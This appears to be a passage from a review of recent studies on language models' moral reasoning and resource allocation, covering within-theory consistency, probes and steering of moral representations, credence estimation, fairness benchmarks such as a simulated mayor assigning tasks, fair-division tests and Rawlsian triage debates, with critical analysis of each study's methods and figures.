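*Incoherent by Design?* (August 2026) looks for contradictions in language models' answers within a single ethical theory. The researchers wrote four scenarios, including a lie to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. They paired each scenario with nine short arguments, three from each of three theories, for a total of 36 prompts. Three small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B) answered each prompt. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, a formal language with symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. The researchers compared the three answers for each scenario and theory in pairs.

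| Theory | Pairs in conflict |
|---|---|
| Deontology | 9 of 36 |
| Utilitarianism | 7 of 36 |
| Virtue ethics | 3 of 36 |

The researchers report contradiction rates of up to 78%. The highest rate was for the deontological pairs about the mother with dementia, where seven of nine conflicted. Across all scenarios and theories, 19 of 108 pairs (18%) conflicted.

Even 18% may be too high, because some of the conflicts are doubtful. In one of Llama's answers about the mother, the right choice depends on motives and consequences. In another, it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her, and on the long-term consequences. This pair is counted as inconsistent because the two conditions differ. But both can be true, and a person who said both in one conversation would sound vague rather than incoherent.

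The prompts also invite different answers. One deontological prompt says that lying to the mother violates a universal duty to tell the truth, and another says that telling her the truth neglects a duty to protect her. Both end by asking whether "this" is morally correct, but "this" refers to lying in the first prompt and telling the truth in the second. No prompt names deontology or asks the model to stay within it. The study therefore shows that small models follow the considerations a prompt emphasises, which is a fault in an adviser, but not that they fail to apply a theory they have adopted.

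A stricter test would specify the theory and include cases with a definite answer. Under the utilitarian sum, plan A is the best clinic plan however anyone describes the patients, so a model told to use that rule makes a mistake if it picks C.

### Finding theories inside a model

Wording might matter less if a model had a stable internal representation of each theory. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, looked for such representations. They first had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about 1,200 everyday scenarios in four steps, yielding 3,596 usable responses. For each step, GPT-oss-120b divided 100 points among *MoReBench*'s five theories according to how much the text drew on each.

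The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, and only 16% to 18% of responses kept the same leading theory throughout. However, the leading theory typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift in emphasis could count as a change of theory. All three models leaned towards utilitarianism at the third step. The prompt for that step asked them to consider multiple perspectives, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge may have encouraged them to compare costs and benefits.

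In a smaller experiment with six OpenAI models and 100 scenarios, making the models stick to one named theory lowered their accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%. Accuracy means agreement with the everyday moral judgements supplied with the scenarios. A faithful Kantian or utilitarian should sometimes disagree with those judgements, so the drop doesn't show that the models reasoned badly within the theories.

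Huang and colleagues then used linear probes to examine the internal states of Llama and Qwen. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, 8,192 in these two models. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers trained one probe per layer to predict how GPT-oss-120b had divided its 100 points, using 350 scenarios for training and 75 others for testing. They compared each probe with a baseline that made its predictions only from which of the four steps was being examined. The best probe's error was 22% below the baseline's for Llama, at layer 63 of 81, and 17% below it for Qwen, at layer 17.

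A probe that predicts well on new cases shows that the layer contains easily extracted information about the theories, but not that the model uses this information to choose. Similarly, a hospital's records may reveal a patient's religion even if the formula that ranks patients doesn't use it. The researchers read the internal state at the end of each step, just after the model had written that step's text. If the text mentions duties and promises, the state will probably reflect those words, and the probe could detect "deontology" even if no theory influenced the verdict.

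Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by changing its internal state and checking whether its choices change as the theory predicts. Huang and colleagues tried a version of this called steering. They computed the average difference between the internal states of responses that kept to one theory and those of responses that switched, then added a multiple of that difference to the model's internal state as it wrote. Without steering, Qwen's responses that kept to one theory were 2.8 percentage points more accurate than its other responses. Steering widened this gap to 4.0 points in Qwen but changed it from 1.3 points to −0.2 in Llama.

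These changes are small and go in opposite directions, and the comparison isn't clean because the steered models ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones. Without generating new text, the researchers also estimated that steering would most reduce switching between theories at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen, far from the layers where the probes worked best. So the layers where a theory is easiest to detect may not be the ones where it has an effect. The reported results cover how consistently the models reasoned and how accurate they were, but not whether strengthening a "utilitarian" signal makes a model choose as a utilitarian would.

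### Does a model that can argue every side have credences?

A model can score well under all five theories without giving credence to any of them, just as a classifier can recognise deontological reasoning without accepting it. The model would probably give numbers if asked for its credences, but these would be weak evidence of its actual credences unless they matched its choices.

Researchers could also estimate a model's credences from its repeated answers. The rewording study put each of 200 dilemmas to each model 15 times. GPT-4.1 almost always gave the same verdict, while DeepSeek V3 varied more, and the verdicts that varied were also the most likely to change when the researchers reworded the case. Repeated answers can therefore help identify cases where a model's judgement is fragile. But a model that blames the narrator in 12 of 15 runs doesn't necessarily have a credence of 0.8 in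 anything. The proportion depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.4, the value in this study, raises the chance of a one-word verdict from 70% to 89% without changing any argument about ethics. Also, an agent that is unsure between two theories and maximises expected choiceworthiness will make the same choice every time.

In an experiment on 30 dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues replaced three models' thinking traces with reasoning written by experts. The models changed their choices in 1% to 10% of cases when the experts argued for the option already chosen, and in 81% to 92% when the experts argued for the other option. The researchers take this as evidence that the traces influence the answers, which seems right. It also suggests that the models had no moral view firm enough to resist a good argument for the other side.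 The evidence for this isn't conclusive, because the experts' reasoning appeared as the model's own thinking, and the model may simply have reported the conclusion it found there.

Huang and colleagues openly tried to change the judgements in 40 responses from Llama and Qwen. After an appeal to authority, the models reported changing or modifying their judgement in 39 cases. An expert's opinion is some evidence about a moral question, so a small adjustment would be reasonable, but yielding almost every time looks more like deference than like revising a credence.

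None of these experiments was designed to measure credences, but the clinic plans suggest one that could. Suppose plan A gives the three groups (x, 10, 1) and plan C still gives (8, 7, 4). A tester starts with a low x and raises it until the model switches from C to A. If the theories' scores are the total and the lowest level, an agent with a credence of p in utilitarianism and 1 − p in maximin switches when

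p(x − 8) = 3(1 − p)

Switching at x = 11 implies a credence of 0.5, and switching at x = 14 implies one of about 0.33. The credence means little by itself, since using averages instead of totals would make a switch at 11 imply 0.75. It is useful if it predicts the agent's other choices on the same scale. An agent with p = 0.5 should also prefer C to plan B, which gives (5, 5, 5), until group 1's level under C falls below 5. The same p should predict the agent's choices when the tester rewords the question, changes the narrator or replaces the clinics with schools.

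A model that is certain of a blend of the two theories could pass this part of the test, so the tester would also present arguments. A strong objection to maximin, such as its preference for (5, 5, 5) over (100, 100, 4.9), should raise p and move every switching point to match. A weak argument of the same length should move p and the switching points much less, and the effect of an appeal to authority should depend on whether the authority knows about ethics. The order of the arguments should make no difference. These checks wouldn't perfectly separate credences from a blend, since the objection may count against the blend too, but a model that passed would at least have something that works like a credence.

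The models in these studies probably would not pass, because their moral judgements depend too much on how a question is worded and on who argued with them last. Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A designer who needs credences now can store them outside the model and use the model only to score options under each theory, as the combined text models do. The credences would then stay fixed until someone had a reason to change them, although the scores could still vary with the wording of the case. Such scores are easy to produce. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, language models rated 42,501 dilemmas between 0 and 1 under each of five moral categories, including utilitarianism and deontology.

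## How language models divide scarce resources

A model that reasons well about ethical theories may still divide resources badly, so researchers have also tested models as allocators. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 20 language models from that year the role of a small-town mayor. The mayor assigns tasks, one at a time, to 12 workers, which are smaller language models of unequal ability. Each task is a research question or a maths problem, and a worker earns a commission for every task it receives, even if its answer is wrong.

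The researchers ran 63 simulations of 50 tasks each, grouping the tasks so that the same workers tend to do well throughout a simulation. The mayor can reassign a failed task, so each simulation has about 100 assignments. The mayor starts with a table of the workers' scores on standard tests, and after each assignment sees every worker's record so far. The mayor is told to make the allocation both fair and efficient, but not how to weigh the two.

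The benchmark's combined score is efficiency multiplied by fairness. Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by the computing time they took. Fairness is one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each worker received.

### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is the average absolute difference between two people's amounts, over all ordered pairs (including each person paired with herself), divided by twice the mean amount. Clinic plan A gives three people 10, 10 and 1. The absolute differences over the nine pairs add up to 36, so the average is 4. The mean amount is 7, so the coefficient is 4/14, or about 0.29.

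| Plan | Gini coefficient | Total | Total × (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 | 21 | 15 |
| B | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 0.14 | 19 | 16.3 |

Multiplying the total by one minus the coefficient therefore selects plan C. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a formula like this for comparing national incomes.

The coefficient measures equality, not the position of the worst-off. If wellbeing rises from (5, 5, 5) to (6, 6, 12), everyone gains, so a defender of maximin would welcome the change, but the coefficient rises from 0 to 0.17. An allocation can also score high on fairness while giving one worker nothing. In the town, if eleven workers shared the tasks equally and the twelfth got none, fairness would be 0.92. Random assignment scores only 0.817, because chance gives some workers more tasks than others, even though it would leave hardly anyone without tasks.

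If some of the 12 workers share all the tasks equally and the rest get none, the fairness score is the fraction of workers who get tasks. The lowest score of any model, 0.415, is about what would result if five workers shared all the tasks equally.

### Utilitarian values or poor allocation?

Shi and colleagues compared the models with several simple rules. One always picks the worker with the fewest tasks so far and breaks ties by efficiency. Another picks only from the few workers with the best returns so far.

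| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (1st of 20) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 (3rd) | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (4th) | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Grok 4 (16th) | 0.619 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (19th) | 0.444 | 46.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (20th) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random assignment | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
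| Fewest tasks first | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Best returns only | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a "strong default utilitarian orientation". The table gives this conclusion some support. Every model distributed work less equally than random assignment did, and concentrating work on some of the workers produced more correct answers for the cost.

But a mayor who cared mainly about output should have produced far more. Even the most efficient model achieved only 57% of what the best-returns rule did, and GPT-5 achieved 36%. Fifteen of the 20 models had a lower combined score than random assignment, and both of the other rules in the table scored higher than all 20. Grok 4 did worse than the fewest-tasks rule on both equality and efficiency, so no weighting of those two aims can justify its allocations.

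The same is true of the other models if we allow a mixture of rules. An allocator that used the best-returns rule in a random 45% of the simulations and the fewest-tasks rule in the rest would average 0.64 on equality and 76 on efficiency. That is slightly more equal than the most equal model and more efficient than the most efficient one. The models gave up a great deal of equality for little gain in efficiency.

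Efficiency depends on finding the few workers who are both accurate and cheap, so the task isn't trivial. A rule that spread tasks over the six best performers scored only 34.3 on efficiency, barely more than random assignment. Some models probably relied on the wrong information. The initial table of test scores doesn't include costs, yet the number of tasks Grok 4 gave each worker correlated at 0.88 with those scores and at only 0.26 with the worker's actual returns. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 0.56 and 0.76. This explains only part of the failure, since GPT-5's allocations followed actual returns almost as closely as DeepSeek-V3's did and it still came last.

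The word "utilitarian" is also doubtful here, because efficiency in this benchmark does not measure the workers' wellbeing. Every assignment pays one commission, whoever gets it. A utilitarian who counted only commissions would have no reason to favour the best workers, and might prefer bad ones, since each failure leads to another paid attempt. Favouring able workers is utilitarian only if correct answers benefit the town enough, which the benchmark does not specify. A mayor could also favour them on merit, because she thinks good workers deserve more work.

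The results are good evidence that these models will accept a lot of inequality when one recipient looks more capable than another, but weak evidence that the models hold utilitarian values.

### Short answers and social pressure

Shi and colleagues also limited how much nine of the models could write before each choice. They report that models became more utilitarian when they reasoned less, with equality falling and efficiency rising. Their detailed figures support the fall in equality but not the rise in efficiency. When models could write only one short sentence of reasoning, equality fell in eight of the nine, but efficiency rose in only five. Hunyuan-TurboS fell from 0.446 to 0.262 on equality and from 69 to 47 on efficiency, so it concentrated work among fewer people without the gain in efficiency that would make this utilitarian.

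The researchers also tested whether adding a sentence or two to the instructions would make ten models divide resources more equally. One version threatened the mayor with dismissal for being unfair, and another promised a stronger position as mayor for being fair. Each raised the equality score by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by six or seven points. Two softer versions, which appealed to justice and to the team's shared values, raised the equality score by only 0.02 or 0.03.

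Shi and colleagues infer that models respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. But the threat and the promise of a reward both began with an order, "You must be fair to ensure the welfare of each member", whereas the softer versions only praised fairness. The models may have been responding to the order instead. The researchers would have needed a version with the order but no threat or reward to separate the two explanations.

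The order also had a limited effect. The highest equality score under any kind of pressure was Kimi K2's 0.776, still below the score for random assignment. The models probably didn't take "fair" to mean equal shares. The other explanation is that they could not work out how to be more equal, which is unlikely because the fewest-tasks rule is so simple.

### Other standards of fairness

Whether a division is fair depends partly on what people want. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example in which two people, here called Kim and Lee, value three indivisible goods differently.

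| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Kim | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Value to Lee | 35 | 40 | 25 |

The largest total comes from giving Kim goods 1 and 3 and Lee good 2, for values of (80, 40). Maximin instead gives Kim good 1 and Lee the other two, for (45, 65). Research on fair division mostly uses different standards:

- A division is envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to her own.
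- It is proportional if each of n people gets at least 1/n of the value she places on all the goods together. Kim and Lee each value everything at 100, so each would need at least 50.
- A person's maximin share is the most she could guarantee herself by sorting the goods into n bundles and then receiving the one she likes least. Kim's is 45, because she would put good 1 in one bundle and the other two in the other. Lee's is 40.

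No division of all three goods is envy-free or proportional. The allocator could remove the envy by discarding good 3 and giving Kim good 1 and Lee good 2, but this would leave Lee worse off than under the maximin division and make nobody better off.

The maximin share is easy to confuse with Rawlsian maximin. A person's maximin share is a minimum based on her own valuations, and several divisions may give everyone at least that much. Here both the utilitarian and maximin divisions give Kim and Lee at least their maximin shares. Rawlsian maximin compares people's levels with each other, and here it allows only (45, 65).

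Hosseini and Khanna gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten problems of this kind, some of which also included money to divide. They asked for the fairest division 100 times per problem and compared the answers with people's answers from an earlier study. In one problem, only one division gave everyone equal value. About a third of the people chose it, but GPT-4o did so once in 100 attempts and the other models never did.

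The format of the question made a large difference. When the models could pick from a short list of divisions, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose it too, while Gemini and Llama almost never did. If GPT-4o valued a large total more than equality, it should have favored the larger total in both formats.

The models' explanations suggest a simpler cause. The models often handed out goods one at a time, giving each to someone who valued it highly. When values add up, giving each good to whoever values it most always produces the largest total, whatever the allocator's goal. An easy procedure can therefore look like a moral preference. Something similar may have happened in the town, where the easiest procedure is to give each task to whoever seems best at it.

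### Judging one's own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge their own share of goods instead of dividing goods among others. The model plays one of four pirates who have found ten items of treasure. In one question, its pirate values the whole treasure at $236, which makes a proportional share $59. The pirate receives a trophy and a jacket that it values at $73, and the model has to say whether this is acceptable. The researchers gave each model the same sequences of questions that 150 people had answered, ten per person.

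The models agreed with the corresponding person's answer 55% to 67% of the time. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would agree 50% of the time. Phi-4-14B, a small model, agreed most often, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model tested, agreed 61% of the time. Perfect agreement was impossible because people disagree among themselves, and the models matched them best when a share was very small or very large. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites research in which people's answers about who should get a kidney were also diverse and unstable.

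Most of the models were stricter than people. The next table covers shares that were proportional or met one of two weaker standards, one of which is the maximin share.

| Judge | Accepts when it sees only its own share | Accepts when it sees everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 77% | 73% |
| Phi-4-14B | 36% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33% | 19% |

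GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro became stricter when they could see the other bundles, because some of those bundles were worth more to them than their own. Across all questions that showed every bundle, most models accepted envy-free shares more often than people did and accepted every other kind of share less often.

Insisting on an exactly fair division can work against the user when no such division exists. An assistant bargaining for Kim that insisted on an envy-free or proportional division would reject both the utilitarian division and the maximin one, although she might be happy with either.

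The standard the models used also depended on the question. Han and colleagues had another model classify the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4-14B. When the models were shown only their own share, they mostly checked whether it was proportional. When they were shown everyone's bundles and valuations and asked whether their share was acceptable, they mostly checked for envy. When asked whether they would swap bundles, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was envy-free.

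This last change is less worrying than it sounds, because the study counts a refusal to swap as a judgement that the share is fair, and a person can think her share fair and still want a better one. People's acceptance fell from 73% to 31% when the question changed in this way. The change still matters to designers, since an assistant asked whether to trade may not consider fairness at all.

People and models also made different swaps. When a swap would leave neither side worse off, every model took it more than 80% of the time, while people took it less than half the time. But a substantial fraction of people gave up value to help another pirate, which most of the models never did. When Phi-4-14B was trained on the human answers, it mostly learned to give the most common answer and didn't come to judge more as people do.

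### Telling a model to follow Rawls

Models asked about medical priorities don't look utilitarian. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on conflicts between the standard principles of medical ethics, and all of them put justice first. The models mostly understood justice as equal distribution, not as priority for the worst-off. Together with the results from the town, this makes it hard to attribute any single default theory to language models, because the theory that fits them depends on whether they choose between principles or assign tasks to workers.

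In many cases, utilitarian and Rawlsian reasoning support the same choice. One text analysed in *Incoherent by Design?* recommends spending a library budget on neglected rural branches because the money does more good there, which satisfies a utilitarian, and because it helps the least advantaged, which satisfies a Rawlsian. A test that distinguishes the two theories needs a case where the option that does the most total good is not the best one for the worst-off.

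*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) describes how hospital triage often puts the worst-off patients first in normal times but shifts towards saving the most lives in a crisis, as New York's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators in a pandemic did. A language model that made the same shift would therefore not necessarily be inconsistent.

Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, used triage to test what happens when a model has an ethical theory to follow. Two agents, built on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, debated for three rounds how to divide a hospital's resources among eight patients. One agent could look up texts about the theory, and the other could not. The researchers repeated this for 50 groups of patients per theory. They measured the share of each patient's needs that an allocation met, then calculated a utilitarian score by adding up these shares, weighted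 by each patient's chance of survival.

| Texts given to the first agent | Utilitarian score of its final proposal | Lowest share of needs met |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.2 | 0.504 |
| Rawlsian | 4.9 | 0.668 |
| Egalitarian | 5.1 | 0.673 |
| Care ethics | 5.4 | 0.703 |
| Prioritarian | 5.5 | 0.743 |

Compared with utilitarian texts, Rawlsian texts changed the allocation in the right direction, raising the lowest share of needs met by about a third and slightly lowering the utilitarian score. But agents with prioritarian texts outperformed the Rawlsian agents on the Rawlsian measure and the utilitarian agents on the utilitarian measure. The Rawlsian agents ranked only fourth of five on the Rawlsian measure, because they leaned towards their theory without working out which allocation it requires.

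The experiment has several limitations. The results don't include a pair of agents without any texts, so it is unclear whether Rawlsian texts help the worst-off or utilitarian ones harm them. A patient's need for nursing counts as met if she gets any nursing, so spreading nursing and similar resources thinly satisfies both theories. The theories then conflict mainly over beds, ventilators and surgery. The utilitarian scores are also puzzling. If survival chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the researchers describe, the total for eight patients would average only about 4 even with every need met, but all five scores are higher. The figures for the lowest share don't have this problem.

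The Rawlsian agent had little success persuading its partner. The partner's final proposal met 37% of the worst-off patient's needs, compared with 42% when it debated a utilitarian agent. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that discriminated by age, race and other traits, the new partner's final proposal met 6% of those needs. The share in the Rawlsian agent's own proposal fell from 66.8% to 59.3%.

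An earlier test by Hosseini and Khanna also had mixed results. They told four models to care about the worst-off person when dividing goods. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the maximin division in a sizeable minority of their answers, but no model did so in most of its answers. Since these models and the ones in the triage debates are all fairly old, newer ones may follow such instructions better.

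Testing whether a model reasons as Rawls describes also requires varying what it knows about its own position. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) proposes comparing a model's choices when it has no assigned identity, when it is told it is rich or poor, when it doesn't know which position it will occupy, and when it has an equal chance of occupying each. A model that follows Rawls should protect the worst-off when it doesn't know its position. If it switches to the larger total when the chances are equal, it is reasoning more like Harsanyi.

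Neuman also suggests using invented groups such as "Orins" and "Belans", so that the model can't rely on familiar opinions about real ones. Another version makes the historically dominant group the poorest. A model that applies maximin should then help that group, while one that has only learned which groups usually deserve sympathy will help a better-off group instead.
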